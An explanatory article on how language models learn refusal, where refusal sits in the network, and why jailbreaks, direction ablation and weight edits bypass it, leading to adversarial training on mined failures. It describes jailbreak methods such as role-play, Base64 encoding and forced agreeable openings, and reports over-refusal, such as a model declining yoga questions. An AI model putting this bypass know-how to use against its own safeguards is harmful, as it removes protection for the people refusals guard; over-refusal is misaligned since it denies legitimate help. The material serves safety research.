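# Adversarial training on mined failures to make language model safeguards more robust

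## How models learn to refuse and where refusal sits inside them

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning system more reliable by finding cases in which it fails, adding them to its training data, and training it again. In a chatbot built on a large language model, the safeguard is usually refusal, which means the model declines requests such as help with a weapon. Developers train the model to refuse, but people who want the harmful answer keep finding ways around this. Some recent methods find failures by switching off the parts of the network that refusal depends on. Researchers collect the harmful answers the model then gives, called mined failures, and train it to refuse even with those parts switched off. To follow these methods, a reader needs to know roughly how a language model computes, how training makes it refuse, and how researchers find refusal in the network.

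### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and computes a probability for every possible next token. OLMo-2 1B, the small open model studied in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers.

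Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that came in, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) write it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

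Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The running sum is the residual stream, and every later layer reads from it.

Activations are the numbers a network computes for a particular input. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set in training, and they stay the same for every input. A neuron is a single unit of an MLP, and its activation is one number. Some methods look for refusal in neurons. *Moving the Safety Barrier* (2026), for example, works with a refusal route (the paper's term is "safety route"), which is a set of MLP neurons, spread over several layers, that together support refusal. Other methods look for refusal as a direction in the residual stream.

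### Training a model to refuse

Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues text and refuses little. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then shows it examples of good answers. The loss, in the notation of *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. In refusal training $x$ is a harmful request and $y$ a refusal, so a lower loss means a more probable refusal.

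Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Developers first did this by reinforcement learning from human feedback: they fitted a separate reward model to people's comparisons, then trained the language model to earn high reward without straying far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that one loss can replace both stages. The best solution to the reinforcement learning problem has a known form, and rearranging it expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

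$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible answers, depends only on the prompt. It therefore cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another. The standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences needs only that difference, since it makes the probability of preferring an answer a logistic function of the gap in reward. What remains is the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss:

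$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one; $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all such triples in the data.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. $\pi_{ref}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model as SFT left it.
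- Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an answer relative to the reference.
- $\beta$ scales these changes. In the original problem it sets the price of moving away from the reference.
- $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

At the start, the model and its reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, about 0.69. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and that training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The difference is then $\log 4$, $\sigma$ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22. The example also has less effect on the weights, because the gradient includes a factor that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. For refusal, $y_w$ is a safe answer and $y_l$ a harmful one, so the harmful output of a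 mined failure is a natural candidate for $y_l$.

DPO trains a model to favor one answer over another, regardless of how good either is. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) shows the consequence in Hausa. Adding DPO after SFT reduced false refusals of harmless prompts to 11 percent while the models still refused every harmful one, but 94 to 95 percent of the refusals were in poor Hausa.

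*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two much thinner matrices, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. Developers can add the correction into $W_0$ after training, so the finished model runs no slower than before.

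### The refusal direction

None of these losses has a term for the network's internal computation. As Coalson and Hong (2026) point out in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, training enforces refusal without constraining how the network produces it, so researchers have to examine the network to find out.

Arditi and colleagues did so with a simple estimate. They ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual stream activations over each set, and subtracted:

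$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{harmful}|}\sum_{t \in D_{harmful}} x^{(l)}(t) - \frac{1}{|D_{harmless}|}\sum_{t \in D_{harmless}} x^{(l)}(t)$$

This difference in means is the refusal direction. In a toy model with vectors of two numbers, if the harmful mean is (3,1) and the harmless mean is (1,1), the direction is (2,0), because the means differ only along the first axis.

Any two sets of prompts will differ somewhere in their means, so the subtraction alone proves nothing about refusal. Two interventions test whether the direction causes it. Addition puts $r$ into the activations of a harmless prompt. In the toy model, (1,1) plus (2,0) gives (3,1), the mean of the harmful prompts, and if the direction is enough to cause refusal the model should now refuse. Ablation removes the direction from the activations of a harmful prompt:

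$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. Here $\hat{r}$ is (1,0). An activation of (4,5) has a component of 4 along it, and subtracting (4,0) leaves (0,5). If refusal needs the direction, the model should now answer.

The calculation yields one candidate direction for each layer and token position after the instruction, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that did best on a separate validation set. Across 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, ablating this direction at every layer made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it at one layer made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

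Researchers still use the estimate, but with variations that matter when comparing papers. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse. This split differs from harmful versus harmless whenever the model refuses a harmless prompt or answers a harmful one.

### One direction or several

The 2024 result established that one direction can control refusal, but it did not rule out others. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them by gradient descent, training a vector to pass both the addition and the ablation test while leaving answers to harmless prompts unchanged. They found cones of working directions, where a cone is the set of all combinations of a few basis vectors with no negative coefficients. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every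 model they tried, though the weakest directions in a cone worked less well as the number of dimensions increased.

Basis vectors at right angles to each other are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Ablating one direction changed how strongly the activations expressed the other in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, under which ablating either direction must leave the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Several directions came close to meeting this standard and still controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusal, and ablating four removed at least as much as ablating the difference-in-means direction. However,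 the search trained every direction towards the same target answers, which may limit how distinct the resulting mechanisms are.

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) also found that safety fine-tuning produces several directions that jointly control safety behaviour. Models also represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises 2025 work that extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction just after it, and found that a jailbreak could suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction stayed active. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

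Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, explain how refusal can involve several directions yet behave much as if there were one. They computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime requests, incomplete questions and requests that presuppose a human body. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were only 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, along nearly the same curve. The choice of direction changed the wording of the refusals, which ranged from moral disapproval to a puzzled request for context. Decomposing the activations into finer features gave a small core common to all the kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to a style or subject. Ablation also pointed to a shared core. Removing a direction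 averaged over prompts from all 11 kinds undid 70 to 87 percent of refusals in three models, more than removing the direction from any single kind.

So "the refusal direction" is a useful summary of something with more structure. However, Coalson and Hong found that removing one direction is still enough to disable refusal, so the additional structure does not act as a backup.

### What training does to the mechanism

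If the training losses don't specify a mechanism for refusal, different losses might produce different mechanisms. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*. They trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways: SFT, SFT on examples that reason about safety before answering, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the supervised loss and needs no reference model. They did not test DPO.

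In all three models, the refusal directions from SFT and ORPO resembled each other more than either resembled the direction from reasoning-based SFT. The components that most affected refusal also differed by training method. The researchers identified them by swapping a component's activations between harmful and harmless prompts and measuring the effect on refusal. In Llama, the largest effect under SFT came from one attention head, which worked against refusal. Under reasoning-based SFT it came from an MLP near the end of the network, and under ORPO the effect was spread over many MLPs. Qwen relied mainly on MLPs under every training method, so which components matter also depends on the model's architecture.

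The ORPO results should be read with caution because the objective and the data changed together. ORPO requires pairs of answers, and Nguyen and colleagues trained it on 11,179 prompts, compared with 20,000 for the other two methods. The contrast between plain and reasoning-based SFT is cleaner, and it is the one that held in every model.

Labunets, by contrast, studied the successive released versions of OLMo-2 1B and found that a working refusal direction was present after SFT and kept nearly the same orientation through DPO and reinforcement learning. The two findings are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues applied each method separately to a base model, whereas the later stages of OLMo-2 built on the SFT model. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) reports a similar tendency for behaviour in general, with SFT reorganising internal representations more readily and DPO possibly preserving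 more of them. If this carries over to refusal, ordinary DPO on a model that already refuses will mostly adjust the existing mechanism, and a developer who wants a second one will have to train for it deliberately.

When every refusal in the training data begins with the same token, the first-token updates push the activations in much the same direction. Labunets measures the spread by stable rank, roughly the number of directions that a set of vectors effectively occupies. For the first tokens of the refusals, stable rank equals one divided by the share of the most common opening, so it is 1 if all refusals start with "I" and 8 if eight openings are equally common. Labunets fine-tuned OLMo-2 to refuse 40 chemistry prompts, using between 1 and 16 openings, and compared versions with about the same refusal rate. Versions trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank in their activations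 and a smaller loss of refusal under ablation. The experiment covered only one small model and did not include an attacker who ablates several directions at once.

### Attackers and measures

Ablation requires access to the network, which most users of a chatbot lack. Three kinds of attack differ in what the attacker can touch:

- A prompt attack changes only the text that goes into the model, for instance by role-play or by disguising the request.
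- A white-box attack reads or changes the model's activations or weights. Ablation is one example, and Arditi and colleagues showed that an edit to the weights can make it permanent without any further training.
- Retraining continues training on new examples until the model stops refusing.

The first two overlap in practice. Some attackers use a model's gradients to search for an effective prompt, and Coalson and Hong class these searches as white-box even though the result is only text. It is realistic to assume that attackers have access to an open model's weights, since anyone can download them. Labunets also lists insiders, theft and highly capable adversaries as reasons to assume access.

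Attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that obtain a harmful answer under a given attack. Searching replies for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" takes little compute, but a reply without them may be gibberish, so researchers commonly have a second model judge whether the content is harmful. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts that the model declines, and tests of it tend to use prompts that resemble harmful ones. Some papers instead report the compliance rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model doesn't decline. Neither attack success nor over-refusal is very informative alone, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

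Nguyen and colleagues' results show how attack success and over-refusal can diverge. Each cell gives two percentages. The first is attack success on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests mostly in disguised forms. The second is over-refusal on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Model | Base | SFT | Reasoning-based SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 / 6.0 | 34.3 / 59.6 | 6.7 / 42.8 | 1.2 / 34.4 |
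| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1 / 0.4 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 / 17.2 | 7.4 / 62.4 | 4.3 / 24.0 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

SFT halved attack success in Llama, but the resulting model refused three in five harmless prompts. Results depend just as much on the choice of attack. The Llama model trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 1.2 percent in this test but gave harmful answers to 21.8 percent of the prompts in another collection, WildJailbreak. Small differences also call for caution, because when Nguyen and colleagues ran one of their Gemma models twice under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance.

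## Why a fixed refusal mechanism can be bypassed

A refusal mechanism is fixed if the model relies on the same internal parts whenever it refuses. A bypass is any case where the model gives a harmful answer to a request it would normally refuse. Bypasses happen in three ways, and a defence that works against one may do nothing against another.

### Suppression, uncovered routes and removal

Suppose a model refuses whenever the first number in its activations exceeds 2. A plain request for help cutting down a stop sign produces the activations (3, 1), so the model refuses.

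In suppression, the prompt keeps the refusal signal low. For example, when someone puts a question the model would normally refuse inside a role-play, the signal comes out as 1.2, which is too low to trigger a refusal, and the model answers. The mechanism is still intact, and the model would still refuse the same question if asked plainly.

An uncovered route is a path to the harmful answer that the safeguard does not affect. Suppose the developer tried to erase the model's knowledge of how to cut down signs by changing the neurons that plain questions about it activate. Asking in an unusual format may activate other neurons that lead to the same answer.

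Removing the mechanism requires access to the weights. Someone who has downloaded the model edits it so that the first number is always 0. The model then answers the request without a special prompt.

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusal mechanism. It can work by suppressing that mechanism or by using a route the mechanism doesn't cover. Both look the same from the outside, with an odd prompt followed by a harmful answer, so telling them apart requires measurements inside the network.

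### Explanations from 2023 and 2024

In *Jailbroken*, the first systematic account of jailbreaks, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways in which safety training fails. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, one of their prompts asked GPT-4 to begin its answer with an enthusiastic agreement. Training rewards the model for following a harmless instruction like that, and in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening. When they changed the opening to "Hello!", the attack stopped working.

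The other failure is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training, so a model can understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. GPT-4 could read Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, but its safety training probably included no harmful requests written that way.

Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96 percent of the test prompts, including all 32 adapted from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) by OpenAI and Anthropic. Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not fix either problem, because the training objectives themselves conflict and a more capable model understands more formats that safety training has to cover.

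Their account predicts which prompts will work, but it leaves open what happens in the network. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied that in small models trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with an object, by analogy with "design a bicycle" and "design a bomb", so that only the combination made an input unsafe. They then compared the weights before safety fine-tuning ($W_{IT}$) with the weights after it ($W_{ST}$):

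$$\Delta W = W_{ST} - W_{IT}$$

The weight change $\Delta W$ was small and acted mostly on unsafe inputs. Multiplying the activations of safe inputs by $\Delta W$ gave results close to zero. Successful jailbreaks produced activations so similar to those of safe inputs that $\Delta W$ had little effect on them either, and the model processed the jailbreaks as safe. Stronger attacks produced activations that were more similar to those of safe inputs. Jailbreaks against a model trained with DPO succeeded 31.5 to 97.2 percent of the time, depending on the type. Jain and colleagues also found separate clusters of safe and unsafe activations in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, but their evidence for how attacks evade the weight change comes mainly from the smaller models.

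### The argument from training

Later work supports a more general argument that a fixed mechanism is a weak one. It has four premises:

1. Training rewards a refusing output, however the network produces it.
2. Training therefore tends to settle on a cheap, concentrated mechanism.
3. Whatever weakens that mechanism weakens refusal.
4. Nothing else in the network takes over.

If all four are true, an attacker needs to find only one weak point.

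The premise about rewards follows from the losses, which have no term for the network's internal computation. A network that refuses through a single direction can have the same loss as one that refuses through ten independent directions. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison showed that the training method still affects the mechanism. The method also affects where in the network refusal is strongest. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction peaked at around layers 22 to 30 after SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after fine-tuning on examples with safety reasoning.

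### Why refusal tends to concentrate

One cause of concentration is the repetition of the same opening in refusals, and Labunets derives its effect from the training gradient. Let $h$ be the last-layer activation from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. The matrix $W$ turns $h$ into a score for every token, and $p$ is the resulting list of probabilities. If the refusal in the training data begins with token $r$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is

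$$\nabla_h \ell = Wp - w_r$$

where $w_r$ is the column of $W$ that belongs to $r$. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes $h$ towards $w_r$. If every refusal begins with "I", every harmful prompt contributes the same $w_r$, and only the term $Wp$ differs between prompts.

Labunets checked the prediction on OLMo-2 1B by simulating training steps on sets of 60 prompts. The resulting activation changes had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, close to that of the model's refusal activations. Steps towards refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, and steps towards other answers moved them the opposite way. The average change matched most clearly, while the finer structure matched only partly.

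Repeated refusal wording only partly explains why the gradients for harmful prompts are concentrated in a few directions. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compared gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat for harmful prompts paired with refusals, harmless prompts paired with refusals, and harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. The gradients for harmful prompts stayed concentrated after controls for the shared refusal wording and for each group's average gradient, so varying the wording is unlikely to remove the concentration completely.

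Jain and colleagues' small models show the same tendency. After safety fine-tuning, a single direction accounted for nearly 62 percent of the spread of activations on unsafe inputs (measured by the singular values of their covariance), compared with 12 percent on safe inputs. However, these models learned to answer every unsafe input with the same single token, and Labunets's argument predicts the most concentration in that case.

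Other work has found that safety is concentrated in particular components. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies that traced safety to 50 attention heads in Llama models, found that 5 percent of neurons accounted for more than 90 percent of the causal effect, and bypassed safeguards through a single neuron.

The paper's own results count against a universal rule. In Gemma, after both SFT and ORPO, all the tested components promoted refusal by similar amounts, with normalised effects between 0.24 and 0.47. Whether refusal looks spread out also depends on the measure. In the Llama model trained on safety reasoning, the refusal direction grew gradually, which suggests a distributed mechanism, but a single late MLP had a normalised effect of 0.90.

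An even spread does not guarantee robustness either. The Gemma models trained with SFT and with ORPO both had an even spread, but the SFT model complied with StrongREJECT prompts far more often.

There is therefore good evidence that refusal mechanisms tend to be concentrated, with known exceptions. There is less evidence that they also require only small changes to the model. Jain and colleagues found that a small weight change was enough to produce refusal, but none of these studies compared it with the change needed for a more distributed mechanism.

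### What happens when the mechanism weakens

Coalson and Hong tested how much refusal depends on a single direction by removing one from the activations of four chat models. They ran the test with the difference-in-means direction and again with a direction found by gradient descent. The table shows the attack success rate (%) on 200 harmful prompts. The last column averages the rates for six kinds of jailbreak, with no direction removed.

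| Model | Plain request | Difference-in-means direction removed | Gradient-trained direction removed | Six jailbreaks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 1.0 | 66.5 | 63.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 2.5 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 10.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 2.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 40.9 |
| Gemma2-9B | 1.5 | 60.0 | 44.0 | 47.5 |

Removing a single direction raised attack success from 2.5 percent or less to at least 44 percent in every model. Gemma2-9B still gave no harmful answer to 40 percent of the prompts with its difference-in-means direction removed.

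Coalson and Hong then measured how strongly jailbreak prompts activate the same direction, using cosine similarity averaged across layers. All six kinds of jailbreak reduced this similarity compared with the plain harmful requests, by up to 83 percent. The attacks had little else in common. Some used automated search to find an effective prompt, some used templates shared online, and some rephrased the request persuasively.

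This is good evidence that suppression is common, but it doesn't show that suppression causes the harmful answers. One further experiment comes closer. FlipAttack, which disguises a request by changing its word order, succeeded 82 percent of the time against a version of Gemma2-9B with additional refusal training, and reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96.4 percent. When Coalson and Hong restored this activation as the model answered, the attack's success rate fell to zero. Adding a random vector of the same size left the rate at 80 percent, so the effect was specific to the refusal direction.

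Even so, the attack probably does more than suppress one direction. In the same model, removing the difference-in-means direction from plain requests gave an attack success rate of only 42.5 percent, about half that of FlipAttack. Restoring the direction shows that enough of the refusal signal will stop the attack. But it resembles the addition test, which makes models refuse even harmless requests, so it doesn't rule out other effects of the attack.

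The table also shows that a model can rely heavily on a single direction for refusal and still be hard to jailbreak. Llama3-8B almost completely stopped refusing when it lost one direction, yet it had the lowest average attack success under the six jailbreaks. Gemma2-9B lost the least refusal under removal but was the easiest to jailbreak. Removal shows how much refusal depends on the direction, but to jailbreak the model, an attacker also has to find a prompt that suppresses that direction.

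In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues tested seven jailbreak strategies on five models and estimated how much each attention head and MLP contributed to refusing or agreeing. Jailbreaks weakened the components that promote refusal and strengthened those that promote agreement. Refusal can therefore fail partly because the signal to agree outweighs it, and a defence that only protects the refusal signal may not be enough.

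He and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts using model activations, and found that jailbreaks moved harmful requests towards the harmless side. This seems to conflict with the 2025 work that *Minionese* summarises, in which a model still represented a request as harmful while its refusal signal was suppressed. The two results may be compatible, because chat models refuse most plainly harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so a classifier trained on such prompts can pick up the refusal signal as well as harmfulness. The 2025 work separated harmfulness from refusal by measuring them at different tokens. If a model still represents a request as harmful during a jailbreak, training could in principle connect that representation to refusal by another route.

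### Harmful answers by uncovered routes

Some bypasses work without weakening refusal. The clearest evidence comes from machine unlearning, which tries to delete harmful knowledge from a model. A typical method makes harmful answers to a set of direct questions less likely while preserving performance on ordinary text. If the knowledge were gone, no prompt could recover it.

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, tested this with about 70,000 jailbreak prompts made by six methods. Eraser, an earlier unlearning method, reduced the attack success rate from 21.2 to 14.8 percent in Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 16.4 to 15.9 percent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

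To find out why jailbreaks still worked after unlearning, Wang and colleagues scored the model's parameters by their importance for each input and compared successful jailbreaks with direct harmful questions. In the middle layers, the parameters important for jailbreaks hardly overlapped with those important for direct questions. The jailbreaks mainly activated parameters that the unlearning had not erased. The researchers then traced how information passed between layers. From the middle layers onwards, the jailbreak paths gradually converged with the path of the direct harmful questions and led to the same kind of output.

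The low overlap in the middle layers could also arise because jailbreak prompts usually contain a lot of text besides the request, and some of the differing parameters may only be processing that text. The later convergence is harder to explain this way.

Wang and colleagues also retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat on jailbreaks that still worked, limiting the changes to a different group of layers each time. This is a more practical test of which layers the paths run through. Each cell gives the attack success rate after retraining, in percent, and the first three columns cover separate sources of jailbreak prompts.

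| Layers changed | GPTFuzzer | ReNeLLM | Jailbroken | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 10.5 | 36.7 | 4.2 | 23.1 |
| 11–20 | 1.2 | 24.9 | 16.0 | 13.1 |
| Last four | 3.6 | 17.7 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Middle to last | 0.1 | 12.5 | 3.2 | 6.5 |

Changing the last four layers gave a lower average than changing the early or middle ones, as one would expect if the paths converge late. Changing the middle layers and all later ones worked better still. But for the "Jailbroken" prompts, changing the first eleven layers worked much better than changing only the last four.

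This diagnosis limits the argument from training, because an attacker does not always have to weaken the mechanism. Harmful computation can bypass a safeguard that covers only some routes. The convergence of these routes also suggests that a safeguard late in the network could cover many of them. However, Wang and colleagues studied erased knowledge, and a model trained only to refuse still has its knowledge, so their result does not show that jailbreaks of such a model avoid its refusal route.

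Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, looked for rerouting in an ordinary chat model, Llama-2-7B-chat. An attribution graph shows which internal features influence which others for a given prompt. They built graphs for 30 pairs, each consisting of a harmless prompt and an attack, and took the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph. The strength $A$ of a path is the product of the weights of its links. Path rerouting is the average, over these paths, of

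$$R(p) = \frac{|A(p;\tilde{x}) - A(p;x)|}{A(p;x) + \epsilon}$$

where $x$ is the harmless prompt, $\tilde{x}$ is the attack, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a path's strength drops from 0.20 to 0.05, $R$ is 0.75.

They correlated this and three other measures with whether the attack succeeded. Graph deviation measures how much the two graphs differ. Attack emergence counts the features that appear only under attack, and safety suppression counts the features that lose more than half their activation.

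| Measure | Correlation with success | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.189 to 0.722 | 0.010 |
| Graph deviation | 0.210 | 0.010 to 0.483 | 0.264 |
| Attack emergence | 0.163 | −0.070 to 0.605 | 0.389 |
| Safety suppression | −0.127 | −0.227 to −0.003 | 0.503 |

Wagle and colleagues' data are too weak to support their conclusion that successful jailbreaks go around safety features instead of suppressing them. Only 4 of the 30 attacks succeeded, and all four led from a harmless topic to a harmful one. Every attack that used a persona or told the model to ignore its instructions failed, so the correlation comes almost entirely from one style of prompt. Three of the intervals exclude zero, two of them despite large p-values, although Wagle and colleagues write that only the interval for path rerouting does. The estimates are unstable because so few attacks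 succeeded.

A more basic problem is that the baseline prompt is a harmless request, such as one to explain gravity, which gives the model no reason to refuse. Features that promote refusal would mostly be inactive on that prompt, so the suppression measure could hardly detect their loss. Path rerouting likewise shows how far the computation has moved from that of a harmless request, not whether it has avoided a refusal route.

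The follow-up tests did not settle the question. Wagle and colleagues switched off the three features that had grown most in each of four successful attacks, but refusal never returned. They also repeated the analysis on 500 pairs with unrelated topics. Although 42 of those attacks succeeded, the measure was zero for every pair because the paired graphs shared no paths to compare. The results are a reason to investigate rerouting, but they are not evidence against suppression.

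### Fail-open refusal

The remaining premise is that no other mechanism takes over when the refusal mechanism fails. Coalson and Hong call this kind of refusal fail-open, a term from engineering. An electric door lock that opens in a power cut fails open, and one that stays locked fails closed. A fail-closed model would still refuse after losing part of its refusal mechanism.

A model can have several refusal features and still have no backup when one is removed. Suppose a model refuses when two features add up to more than 1, and a harmful request gives them values of 0.7 and 0.5. Either feature can cause a refusal on a harmless prompt if it is raised far enough. But if an attacker removes either one, the total for the harmful request falls to 0.5 or 0.7 and the model answers. For the features to back each other up, each would have to exceed 1 alone, or rise above 1 when the other was removed.

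Coalson and Hong found the same gap in a control experiment on Llama3-8B. In each round, they trained the model to refuse with one refusal direction switched off, but left the directions from earlier rounds available. Five of the ten directions they identified could each reduce compliance to below 80 percent when added to harmless prompts. But as they removed the ten directions cumulatively, attack success rose steadily from 0 to 97 percent. It reached only 1 percent in a model trained with all the earlier directions switched off as well. The steady rise suggests that the control model probably tolerated the loss of one direction better than an ordinary chat model does, although it still could not refuse once it had lost all ten.

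Networks sometimes compensate for changes to their components, which could make refusal harder to bypass if they restored it after an attack suppressed it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that compensation occurred in the Gemma model trained with SFT, because attack success barely changed when they pushed a single attention head towards refusal. But in that case the other components would have cancelled a push towards refusal, which doesn't show that they could restore refusal once it was suppressed.

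Coalson and Hong removed the refusal direction at every layer and every token, so the ablation would also erase the contribution of any later component that compensated by writing to the same direction. The collapse therefore shows that refusal passes through a shared bottleneck, but not that only one component produces the signal. The model might still recover from a smaller failure, such as the loss of one attention head.

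The single-direction collapse is strong evidence that refusal fails open in these four models, which have 2 to 9 billion parameters. None is a reasoning model. Coalson and Hong point out that training a model to reason may produce different refusal mechanisms, including nonlinear ones, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

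## What a mined failure is, and how failures found with prompts become training data

Ordinary chat models tend to answer harmful prompts when their refusal mechanism is disrupted, so a developer who wants refusal to hold under attack has to train for that. The training needs examples of refusal failing. A mined failure is a case where the model's safeguard fails, found by searching with the model itself. Its record contains the harmful prompt, the circumstances in which the model answered it, and the harmful answer. Adding a safe answer to the same prompt makes a failure pair, the form of data that DPO needs.

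The circumstances of a failure can be a disguise in the prompt or a change inside the network. Searching with prompts doesn't change the network, so an ordinary user could cause any failure found this way.

### What counts as a mined failure

A curated attack dataset contains prompts that people or other models wrote, and many of them don't work on a given model. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) took 5,000 attack prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset and sampled 64 answers to each from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For 2,607 of the prompts, none of the 64 answers was harmful, so those attacks don't count as failures of this model.

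In 2024, Jiang and colleagues developed WildTeaming, a forerunner of today's mining methods. They mined jailbreak tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots, then had language models combine the tactics into new prompts. The result, WildJailbreak, was one fixed set of prompts for every model. Later methods start from sets like this and look for the prompts that defeat the particular model being trained.

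A red-team report often describes a weakness in an earlier version of the model. The weakness becomes a mined failure once someone runs the attack on the current model and records a harmful answer.

Developers can also skip prompts and simulate what an attack does inside the network. *Steering Beyond the Support*, for example, simulates the activations of a jailbroken model without any knowledge of jailbreak strategies. This can cover internal states that no known attack produces, but possibly no real prompt would produce them either. A simulated state alone is not a mined failure. To get one, the developer has to let the model write an answer from that state and record a case where the answer is harmful.

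### Borderline cases

A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in twenty samples counts as a failure, because a user can ask again. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of getting a harmful answer, twenty attempts have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one.

Rare failures are easy to miss. A prompt that gets a harmful answer once in 64 attempts on average will get none in twenty samples 73 percent of the time. Tests with greedy decoding miss even more, because the model always picks the most probable next token and so gives only one answer per prompt. In Gupta and colleagues' search, 48 percent of the prompts got at least one harmful answer in 64 samples. The attack success rate against the same model was 11.5 percent on held-out WildJailbreak prompts with greedy decoding. The two sets of prompts differ, but most of the gap is probably because only the search counted rare failures.

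A harmless prompt can also look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The model should answer it, and a refusal counts as over-refusal, not as a mined failure. The search therefore needs a label for the request as well as for the answer. Some methods look for over-refusals as well as harmful answers. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacking model against a defending one, and rewards the attacker both for harmful answers to harmful requests and for refusals of harmless ones.

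A judge's mistake can also easily end up in the training data as if it were a mined failure. Suppose the judges wrongly flag one safe answer in a thousand, independently each time. A prompt that never produces a harmful answer then has a 6 percent chance of at least one flag in 64 samples. If they wrongly flag one in a hundred, the chance is 47 percent. Judging a harmful answer to be safe may do more damage, because the model can then learn to give that answer.

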